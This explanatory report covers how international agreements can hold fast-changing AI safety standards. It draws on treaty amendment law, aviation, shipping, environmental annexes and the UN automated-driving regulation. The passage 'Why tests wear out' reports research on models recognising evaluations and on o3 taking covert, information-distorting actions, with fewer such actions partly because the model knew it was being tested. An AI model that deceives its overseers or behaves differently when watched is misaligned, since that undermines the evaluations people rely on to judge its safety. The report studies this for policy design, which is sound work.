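# Writing fast-changing technical safety standards into international agreements

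## Treaties, technical standards and why they change at different speeds

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A technical standard is a detailed specification for building, testing or running something, such as the thickness of a ship's plating, the lighting of a runway or the amount of a chemical that a factory may release. Many treaties contain or rely on technical standards. Governments negotiate a treaty over years and expect it to last for decades, but engineers may want to revise a standard every year or two.

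The gap is wider still for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Within months, companies change the methods they use to try to make AI systems safe and the tests they use to judge the results. Governments that wanted an international agreement on AI safety would have to decide what to write into the treaty, what to keep outside it, and who may update the technical rules without renegotiating the whole agreement. Governments faced earlier versions of this problem in aviation, shipping and the protection of the ozone layer, and their solutions differ considerably. All of these solutions depart from the ordinary procedure for amending treaties, which is slow for reasons that states mostly consider good.

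### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the ordinary rules for making treaties. Negotiators first settle a text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose a different rule by the same majority. Adoption does not yet bind any state to the treaty's terms. A state then signs, usually subject to ratification. Such a signature obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

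A state gives its full consent through ratification, the formal act that establishes internationally that it accepts the treaty as binding. In practice, the government deposits a document with the depositary, the state or organisation that has custody of the treaty. A state that missed the period for signing can accede instead, with the same legal effect. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook by United Nations lawyers for people who draft treaties, explains that signing and ratification are separate steps so that a government has time to seek approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. The interval also gives a parliament the chance to refuse approval.

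Ratification by one state is not enough to bring a treaty into force. The treaty's text normally sets the condition, often a number of ratifications, such as 22 for the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism and 60 for the statute of the International Criminal Court. If the text is silent, the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a fair example of how long this can take. The conference adopted it in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

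### Why an amendment binds only the states that accept it

Under article 39 of the Vienna Convention, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and the rules for making a treaty apply to that agreement too, so an amendment is legally a new treaty. Article 40 adds that every party must be notified of the proposal and may take part in the decision and the negotiation. Most importantly here, it also provides that the amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it. This follows from the more basic rule in article 34 that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. If a majority could amend the text for everyone, a state that ratified a treaty would be accepting in advance any changes the majority later made.

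Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows some parties to a multilateral treaty to change it among themselves if the treaty provides for this. They may also do so if the treaty does not forbid it, as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties and is compatible with the treaty's overall purpose.

When an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, a treaty can split into versions. Suppose A, B and C are parties to a treaty, and only A and B accept an amendment. The amended text governs relations between A and B, while the original text still governs C's relations with each of them. If D joins later without stating otherwise, it is bound by the amended text towards A and B and by the original text towards C.

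Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, suggest measuring the split by counting pairs of states. A treaty among *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six states make 15. If one of the six refuses an amendment, the old text still governs 5 of the 15 pairs; if two refuse, it governs 9, more than half. The count treats every pair alike, which is a weakness for a subject like AI, where a few states have most of the capable developers and a refusal by one of them could matter more than twenty refusals by other states.

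Parties to the same treaty sometimes accept different updates to it. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts long-lived toxic chemicals, and its parties have repeatedly added substances to the original list of 12. Bélanger and Morin found that Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China 11.

Binding only the states that accept an amendment becomes absurd when the amendment changes an institution. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002 and, on its terms, bound only the states that had accepted it. As the United Nations handbook points out, the committee would have had ten members for some states and eighteen for others. The parties sensibly ignored this and treated the amendment as binding on all of them.

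### Nine years and eight months for four seats

A recent case from aviation shows how long the ordinary route takes. The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for civil flight. Article 50(a) fixes the size of ICAO's governing Council, and Article 56 fixes the size of the Air Navigation Commission, the main technical body, whose proposals go to the Council.

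In October 2016 the ICAO Assembly approved two amendments, to enlarge the Council from 36 members to 40 and the Air Navigation Commission from 19 to 21. It recommended that states ratify them "most urgently", according to ICAO's *Protocols Amending Articles 50 (a) and 56*. Each amendment needed 128 ratifications, about two thirds of the membership. ICAO announced that the total reached 100 on 1 August 2024, when Cyprus and Equatorial Guinea ratified together. Ecuador supplied the 128th ratification on 12 June 2026, and ICAO confirmed that both amendments took effect immediately.

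The amendment to Article 50(a) took nine years and eight months to go from signature to entry into force. The Assembly then needed an extraordinary session to fill the new Council seats, and on 20 November 2026, more than ten years after signature, it elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database lists separate, later dates for the states that joined late: 19 June for Iran, 2 July for Antigua and Barbuda, and 10 July for Japan (Overheid.nl, *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 50(a)*).

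Amendments do not always take this long. The Council began with 21 members, and in 2016 states amended the same article for the fifth time to enlarge it. States signed the first enlargement on 21 June 1961, and it was in force by 17 July 1962, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. ICAO was a much smaller organisation then. Parliaments also have little reason to hurry over four extra seats, and a frightening accident might prompt them to act faster. But the 2016 amendments were about as easy as amendments get. They required nothing of airlines and cost governments almost nothing, yet well over a hundred states still had to ratify them individually.

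The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization waited a decade for four more members, but during that time it could adopt new technical standards for aviation, because those need no ratification.

### A stable text with a changeable technical part

The amendment rules in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so drafters can write a simpler amendment procedure into a treaty from the start. They usually put the purposes, central duties and institutions in the main text, which changes by ordinary amendment. The technical detail goes into annexes, which are equally binding but which a treaty body, such as a council or a meeting of the parties, can revise more simply. States consent to these revisions once, in advance, when they ratify the procedure.

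The rules for changing technical annexes vary a lot. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, limits its annexes to procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. A new annex takes effect one year after the depositary announces it, for every party that has not given written notice that it cannot accept the annex. Silence therefore counts as agreement, an approach that shipping law has taken furthest. Changes to Annex III, the convention's list of controlled chemicals, instead require consensus among the parties and bind all of them from a date they choose.

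The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets deadlines for technical changes. The head of its organisation has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no state objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect for all parties 180 days after the notice of approval. This process takes at most fourteen months and requires no ratification, but a single objection sends the matter to the full conference. The timetable is untested because the treaty has never entered into force.

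All of these procedures depend on separating technical matters from political ones, but an annex can contain political decisions. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, any annex added after the protocol's entry into force may contain only lists, forms and other descriptive material. The parties can adopt or change such an annex by a three-fourths vote if consensus fails, and a country can opt out. This lighter procedure does not cover Annexes A and B, which belong to the original text. Annex B looks like a technical list, but it sets each country's emission limit, which is the substance of the agreement. The drafters therefore required both the full amendment procedure and the written consent of the country concerned to change it. An AI annex could easily have the same character. For example, a table of test scores looks technical, but it is political if it decides whether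 a company may release its product.

### How often states choose a lighter procedure

Bélanger and Morin collected 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, each among three or more states. Slightly fewer than half, 335, contain rules for their own amendment. Some of these treaties have several amendment procedures, so there are 491 procedures in total, 163 of which apply only to annexes. For each procedure, they recorded who must agree to adopt a change, what brings it into force, and whom it then covers. They found 52 combinations of these features and grouped them into four types.

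| Type | Can one state stop the change for everyone? | Can a state that refuses stay in on the old terms? | Procedures | Amendments per treaty, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Yes | Does not arise: all must consent | 166 (33.8%) | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Yes, when the parties adopt it | Yes | 100 (20.4%) | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | No | Yes | 193 (39.3%) | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | No | No: it must accept or leave | 30 (6.1%) | 1.40 |

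More than half of the procedures give every state a veto. Where states let a majority decide, they nearly always give the minority a way to avoid being bound. Only 16 procedures could bind an unwilling state that stays in the treaty, and most of those concern minor matters. Annexes tend to have lighter procedures, and 53 per cent of those written for annexes alone are of the Soft Majority type. This fits the logic of the divided treaty, since it does less harm for states to have different schedules and technical limits than different institutions.

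Treaties with Soft Majority procedures change about three times as often as those with Hard Veto procedures. But they also tend to be larger, with a median of 38 parties compared with 8 for Hard Veto treaties, and states may choose flexible rules where they already expect to need them. The averages in the last column therefore cannot separate the effect of the procedure from the reasons for choosing it. Newer treaties more often contain an amendment procedure, but the mix of types has stayed much the same, with no shift towards easier amendment.

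Hard Veto procedures are more common where one party is much richer than the rest, and in treaties that include the United States or Russia. Treaties that include China tend towards the Soft Majority type, though partly because China has joined fewer environmental treaties and mostly very large ones. Bélanger and Morin hypothesize that this pattern reflects powerful states' reluctance to accept a text that others can change without their consent. Environmental treaties are only one field, but the hypothesis is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the leading AI powers will accept rules that can be changed by majority vote.

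### What would have to keep changing in an AI treaty

AI safety work has two parts that are easily confused, alignment techniques and assurance. Alignment techniques are methods developers use to try to make a system pursue the goals, and keep to the limits, that people intend. A common one is to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers they prefer. Assurance is the evidence and checks used to show that a system is safe enough, including tests for dangerous abilities, attempts by outsiders to make the system misbehave, and monitoring while it is in use. The two are related much as a car's brakes are to a brake test, except that engineers know how brakes fail. Nobody yet knows which alignment techniques will keep working in more capable systems, or which tests would reveal their failure.

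The safety techniques and tests in an annex both become outdated quickly. A technique that keeps one model within its limits may fail on a more capable successor. A test loses its value once every new model passes it, or once developers train their models with the test in mind. An annex could therefore end up requiring a technique that no longer works or accepting a test result that is no longer informative.

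It is hard for a treaty to require "adequate" safety work when what counts as adequate keeps changing. Negotiators could write today's best tests into the main text. But if correcting them took as long as the ICAO amendments, a correction signed in December 2026 would become binding in August 2036. Meanwhile, a developer could pass an obsolete test and hold a valid certificate for a system whose safety the test could never measure. Negotiators could instead write only the word "adequate", which will not become outdated, and leave each government to decide whether its own companies meet it. Or they could let some body revise the technical part without fresh ratification, but then the states whose companies build the most capable systems would have to agree now to rules that nobody has written yet.

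## What an AI safety standard can require

How often an AI annex would need revising depends a good deal on the kind of rule in it. A rule that names a particular test has to change when the test stops working. One that only requires a system to be safe could last for decades, but it gives much less guidance to whoever checks compliance. An annex could contain five kinds of rule, and most real instruments mix them. The sample clauses below don't come from any existing treaty.

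| Kind of rule | Sample clause | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A number | "No developer may use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model without a licence." | Better training methods produce equally dangerous models below the limit. |
| A named technique | "Developers shall train every model on human ratings of its answers." | The technique fails on more capable models, or a better one appears and the clause still demands the old one. |
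| A test with a pass mark | "A developer may release a model only if it scores below 20 per cent on Test T." | Every new model exceeds the mark, developers train with the test in mind, or models recognise the test and behave differently. |
| A process duty | "Developers shall assess risks before release, admit an outside auditor each year and report serious incidents within five days." | The wording ages slowly, but the work can shrink to paperwork while the methods behind it go stale. |
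| A goal shown by a safety case | "Developers shall show, by a structured argument backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk." | The wording hardly ages, but ideas about what counts as good evidence do. |

### Numbers and named techniques

Most proposals for international AI agreements start with a compute threshold, a limit or trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and finds two main reasons why these thresholds are popular. More training computation tends to make a model more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. The computation also runs on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count it, while they can count hardly anything else about an AI model.

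Laws and treaty proposals set different computation thresholds. The European Union's AI Act applies its stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10²⁶. The treaty proposals mostly start lower, and their thresholds differ by a factor of up to ten thousand: Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Researchers also disagree about what to count. Some would count only the main training run, and others would add the computation used to improve the model later or to run it once finished. A developer could gain a lot of capability from whichever computation the annex did not count.

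Other properties, such as the quality of the training data or the design of the model, might track risk more closely than compute, but nobody has a standard way to measure them. A compute threshold is therefore probably the best available filter, provided that somebody keeps lowering it as training becomes more efficient. It only selects models for scrutiny, so a standard also needs a rule for deciding whether a selected model is safe.

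An annex could instead require a specific technique. Building codes do this successfully with materials that engineers have understood for a century. But nobody knows which AI alignment techniques will keep working, so requiring one would make a guess legally binding. It could also do harm by forcing a developer that found a better method to keep using the old one or break the rule. The main instruments discussed below avoid naming techniques, apparently for these reasons.

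### Why tests wear out

A test with a pass mark is attractive because anyone can check the result. However, tests of AI models stay informative for much less time than car crash tests, which have remained informative for decades because the barrier does not change and the car cannot recognise it.

Tests of AI models often become too easy. In November 2023 Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly, and the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39 per cent. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on the hardest subset. A pass mark set at expert level on GPQA would have separated the strongest models from human experts for less than a year.

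Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of some dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur build a weapon. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer show that any of them is safe, or which ones to stop. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be far more convincing than a quiz, but it would be slow enough that a newer model may be on sale by the time the results arrive.

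A model's score can also change significantly with the wording of the prompts, as Scholefield and colleagues note. An annex could specify the wording, but the result would then hold only for that wording.

The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

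In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced the covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have been a response to the test itself. If an annex had set the maximum rate at 1 per cent, the retrained model would have passed, but nobody could have said how much of the margin would remain in ordinary use. Both studies used models from 2025, and more capable successors are unlikely to be worse at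 recognising a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models for the British government, stated in 2024 that evaluations cannot currently serve as "certification" because they cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe. A treaty that made a test score sufficient for release would require tests to provide that assurance. The score can still serve as one piece of evidence among several.

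### Process duties in current instruments

A process duty regulates how a company works and leaves most of the technical content open. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed current example. Independent experts drafted it, the European Commission published it in July 2025, and companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires the makers of the most capable models to write a framework for managing severe risks, evaluate their models, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. After a serious incident, they have two to fifteen days to send a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

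The chapter names few methods. It requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice. The requirement therefore changes as research advances, without an amendment. Signatories have to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, but must work out how themselves. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. Signatories generally have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They are also exempt if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none, which suggests that the drafters expected a shortage.

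ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have taken the process-based approach further. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's management system for AI, including its policies, allocation of responsibility and procedures for assessing risk. An auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but certification does not require a particular model to reach any set level of safety.

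Vehicle regulators are now considering something similar. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System" for carmakers, which would cover training data, model development, testing, software changes and monitoring on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents, the proposal would avoid both AI test procedures for each product and a new approval for each model update. This would understandably appeal to companies that update their software every few weeks, but it also means that an authority would approve the organisation once and then trust it with models the authority has never examined.

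The general weakness of process duties is that a company can carry out every required assessment, document them all properly and still release something dangerous, because the duties set no minimum standard for the result.

### Goals and safety cases

A goal-based standard sets how good the result has to be and leaves the method to those it regulates. To show that it has met the goal, a company usually submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. Suppose the main claim is that a chatbot gives an amateur no real help in making a biological weapon. The company might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but filters stop nearly every attempt to extract it. The company then supports that claim with test results, records of attacks by outsiders and data from actual use,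 and an assessor looks for weaknesses in the argument.

The approach is older than modern AI. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Shipping regulators have taken a goal-based approach to autonomous ships.

A safety case can use all the tests described above, but the developer must also explain why a result means what it appears to mean. A company that relied on the 0.4 per cent figure for o3 would have to address the possibility that the model had recognised the test, and an assessor could reject the argument if the company did not.

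### The UN regulation on automated driving

The best recent example of such a rule for an AI-driven system comes from road transport. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) body, adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Governments use the forum to agree on common technical rules for vehicles, and one of its working groups had been drafting the autonomous driving rules since 2019. The rules apply to any automated driving system (ADS) that can do all of the driving under defined conditions. This includes systems in cars with no driver and in cars whose drivers may look away on a motorway but must take over on request.

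The goal is a system that drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human and poses no unreasonable risk. The more specific requirements are qualitative. For example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, points out that the text sets no numerical performance limits and prescribes no technology. The drafters chose this approach deliberately. In March 2026 the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the World Forum that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

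Manufacturers must run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's development, production and use on the road, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company. Under a proposal for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs, an auditor checks the company's safety policy for principles and objectives, recognition of the risks of automated driving, a clear structure of responsibility, evidence of commitment and a way to engage staff in a culture of safety. Other parts of the guidance cover training plans and the experience of people who make decisions that affect safety.

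The safety case for the driving system begins with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive, including the area, road types, speed limits, weather and surrounding traffic. The manufacturer then identifies hazards, explains how it has dealt with them and presents evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that the simulator is credible.

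*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software to carmakers, quotes the regulation's paragraphs on how much testing is enough. The manufacturer must describe how it finds and generates test scenarios. These must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor, so a million uneventful miles on an empty motorway would not be enough. The plans must give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether the combined results are enough to support the claims in the safety case.

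The manufacturer chooses the targets and has some freedom in interpreting the "competent and careful human driver". The guidance proposal treats this driver as a general comparator, and manufacturers explain how they apply it in each country. They may build a model of a reference driver or define the behaviour expected of a good one, and neither approach has priority. This freedom should keep the regulation usable as the technology changes, but it also means that two manufacturers could set quite different targets for similar cars and both win approval.

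The duties continue after approval, so there is at least some chance of discovering errors in the original argument. Manufacturers must monitor how their systems perform on the road, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to correct the hazard analysis. Each vehicle must carry a recorder that stores safety data in a form investigators can retrieve.

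### Who checks, and whom the rules bind

The World Forum adopted the rules in two versions because its members belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how the versions differ. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries such as Japan, South Korea and EU members. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each government decides whether to put it into national law. According to the Council of the EU, adopting a proposal takes a qualified majority under the 1958 agreement and consensus under the 1998 one.

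Under the 1958 agreement's system of type approval, a public authority examines the vehicle before sale. It reviews the safety case and can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. Before granting approval, it must also be satisfied that the manufacturer has arrangements to keep later vehicles in line with the approved type. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that type approval therefore depends heavily on the file the authority sees before sale, while self-certification depends on the reports that reach the regulator afterwards. Waiting for those reports is hard to defend when an AI system is capable of irreversible harm.

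As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations formally notified governments on 30 July, giving them six months to object, although UN News had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the June vote. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it will be considered adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027. It will not apply to parties that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it on that date. The working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026, so the last stage will have taken about a year, with no ratification required.

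The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, both endorsed the UN driverless vehicle rules, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Neither is subject to the binding version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. China's delegate had told the working party in January that the Chinese rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

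*Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give written reasons if it finds that it cannot. Sidley's lawyers think the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and an argument for the absence of "unreasonable risk" does not meet either requirement. NHTSA is collecting comments until at least July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. An AI treaty built on safety cases could meet the same obstacle wherever national law favors measurable limits.

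### Revision before the rules take effect

Regulators began revising the rules before these were binding on anyone. In September 2026 the working party adopted terms of reference for a second phase of work, and the new drafting group will hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, with the safety case provisions on its agenda (GlobalAutoRegs).

Two papers that governments submitted to an October 2026 drafting meeting, both in GlobalAutoRegs, indicate what the group has to fix. The United Kingdom compared the regulation's requirements with its assessment provisions and found some requirements with no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions that matched no requirement. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. These systems can respond flexibly and need less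 detailed maps, but investigators can see little of how the model reaches a decision, may be unable to reproduce that decision, and can struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then considering whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then drafting amendments.

Much of the detail is in a guidance and interpretation document, separate from the regulation. A May 2026 draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains how to structure a safety case, how assessors can run confirmatory tests and when an occurrence is serious enough to report. It adds no obligations. The working party submitted a version to the World Forum's November session. In principle, regulators can revise such a document whenever they learn something, without changing the legal text.

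### When no assessor can tell

The main objection to a goal-based rule is that it has no effect if assessors cannot tell whether a developer has met the goal. A company could then satisfy the rule just by submitting well-written documents. The UK and Japanese papers give this objection some support, since they found gaps of this sort in a regulation that specialists had worked on for years.

Driverless cars are also easier to assess than general-purpose AI models, because assessors can compare them with human drivers, whose accidents fill large databases. The European Commission checked two simple warning signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, against records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The two signs scored 0.88 and 0.83 at separating crashes from normal driving, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 that Needham and colleagues used. Nobody has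 records of thousands of cases in which an AI model nearly helped someone make a pathogen or nearly escaped its operators' control. A general-purpose model also has no operational design domain, because people use the same system for homework, software and chemistry, and it is not obvious who would count as the competent and careful human to compare it with.

The usual reply is that a goal-based rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Righetti's proposal for more persuasive tests assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they can intervene. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with the argument of Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, a model stays unreleased unless its developer can make a convincing case that it is safe, even if an assessor has found no flaw in it. If the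 science is too immature to support such a case, the developer cannot release the model.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer works only if the annex states what happens when the authority is unsure. A clause such as "the authority shall refuse approval unless satisfied that the system meets the goal" would be enough. Without it, a developer could argue that an undecided authority has no grounds to object, and the government would then have to prove that the system does not meet the goal.

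Even with the clause, the burden of proof does not make assessors better at their work. Assessors who cannot tell a sound safety case from a polished one can either approve the polished ones or refuse everything. Refusing everything amounts to a moratorium, which may be the right policy while the science is this weak, but states should adopt one knowingly rather than find that a licensing office has imposed it. The burden of proof therefore answers the charge of emptiness, but it makes the strictness of the rule depend on the skill and nerve of whoever applies it.

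Mutual recognition makes the dependence on the approving authority's competence worse. Under the 1958 agreement, when one country approves a vehicle, every other country applying the same regulation must treat it as conforming to its own rules. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements would also apply to authorities receiving an approval, and the United Kingdom answered that they would apply only to authorities granting one. This arrangement is sensible for cars, since repeating every assessment would defeat the purpose of mutual recognition. If an AI treaty copied it, a developer could take its safety case to the least demanding authority, and the other states would have to accept the outcome. Those states would need a right to challenge an approval, or joint assessment of the most capable models.

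The evidence favours combining several kinds of requirement in an AI annex. The annex could set the goal and the burden of proof, use a compute threshold to select the models it covers, and require incident reports as a check on past approvals. Tests would go into guidance outside the annex, so experts could replace them when they stop being useful and the annex would seldom need amending. However, the main dispute, over what counts as safe enough, would then move to the guidance and the assessors' offices, where parliaments have no vote and most governments have no representative.

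## How a treaty's text can point to standards kept elsewhere

An AI treaty that leaves its tests in an outside document needs a clause that points to the document, and small differences in the wording of that clause have large effects. If the clause cites "the 2027 edition" of a standard, states know exactly what they have agreed to. If it cites the standard "as revised from time to time", they have agreed to whatever the standard's owner writes next. Drafters can also name no document and require "best available techniques" or the "state of the art", but then somebody has to work out later what those words mean.

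### Fixed editions

A static reference adopts one fixed edition of an outside standard. US federal regulations use this form throughout. eCFR's *Incorporation by Reference* lists a safety specification for air guns dated 28 June 1985, a paint colour from a federal standard of February 1987, and an International Hydrographic Organization resolution on electronic sea charts, as updated in June 2005. If the organization revises its resolution, the US rule will still refer to the June 2005 text.

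The main advantage of citing a fixed edition of a standard is certainty, because a company can look up what the law requires and no outside body can change it. This works well for a paint colour, which doesn't change, but less well for machinery. Bremer, in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, found that as of 2012 federal workplace regulations still referred to crane standards from the 1960s. Manufacturers build to current standards, so an employer may be unable to buy equipment that complies with the old edition, and the newer, noncompliant equipment is probably safer.

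Updating a static reference, which points to a fixed version of a standard, means amending the treaty clause that contains it. The reference therefore belongs in an annex, which is usually easier to amend than the main text.

### Why US agencies may not use dynamic references

A dynamic reference in a treaty adopts whichever version of an outside standard is current, so updates bind automatically. The revision lag is the time between a finding that a rule is out of date and the day the revised rule binds. With a dynamic reference, this lag depends only on the body that writes the standard.

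US federal agencies may not write dynamic references, which automatically adopt each new edition of a standard, into their regulations. Bremer, who studied the practice for a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, thinks the ban is right. It lets people find out what the law is on any given day. It also makes the agency judge each new edition, which could be weaker than the last or serve a purpose other than the agency's. An automatic update could raise a constitutional problem by handing the agency's legal power to a private organisation, and it would deny the public a chance to comment on the change.

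The ban makes updating slow because an agency that wants to adopt a new edition normally has to propose a rule, invite comments and then publish a final rule. Federal regulations contained more than 9,500 references to standards when Bremer wrote, and agencies consistently told her that they lacked the resources to evaluate every revision.

Agencies have found some partial remedies. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer standard if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as effective as equipment built to the old one. The workplace safety agency can treat an employer's use of a newer edition as a trivial violation, though the violation still goes on the employer's record. For uncontroversial updates, an agency can publish a "direct final rule", which takes effect on a set date, but a single adverse comment can stop it.

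Bremer advises against avoiding the problem by keeping standards in guidance. An agency can change guidance quickly but may struggle to punish a company that ignores it. If companies treat the guidance as binding anyway, the agency has in effect made law without consulting the public. An AI annex that left its tests in guidance would therefore need a burden-of-proof clause strong enough to support a refusal or a penalty on its own.

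The most useful American model is probably a toy safety law. In 2008 Congress gave legal force to a toy standard written by ASTM International, a private standards body. When ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission of a revision, the revision takes effect after 180 days unless the commission decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety. An AI treaty could also make updates automatic and let a treaty body block them, but 90 days would be of little use to a body without staff who could evaluate the revision. Bremer points out that ASTM does not have to identify or explain its changes. An AI treaty should require the standards body to do both.

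The United States could perhaps accept a dynamic reference in a treaty, leaving aside the constitutional objections to rule-making by treaty bodies. But its agencies would still have to adopt each new edition of the standard at home, unless Congress passed a law for AI similar to the toy law.

### "Generally accepted" and "relevant" international standards

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea relies heavily on dynamic reference. Article 211(2) requires each state to adopt laws against pollution from ships that fly its flag. These laws must have at least the same effect as "generally accepted international rules and standards" set through "the competent international organization" or a diplomatic conference. In practice that organisation is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, but the article does not name it or list any of its documents.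 When governments tighten a pollution rule at the IMO and the new rule becomes generally accepted, the duty under the convention becomes stricter too. On the usual reading, this applies even to a state that never ratified the IMO treaty containing the rule.

The convention does not define "generally accepted". Lawyers have suggested judging acceptance by counting ratifications, measuring the share of the world's shipping that a rule covers, or looking at what states do in practice. The choice would matter even more for AI, because a count of governments would not show whether the few with leading developers had agreed.

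Under the same phrase, the accepted standards are a minimum for flag states, but a coastal state generally cannot set stricter pollution rules than these for foreign ships in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore. This limit protects shipping from dozens of conflicting national rules. An AI treaty would also have to choose whether its standards are a minimum or a maximum, because a country whose citizens use a foreign model may want stricter rules than the country where the developer is based.

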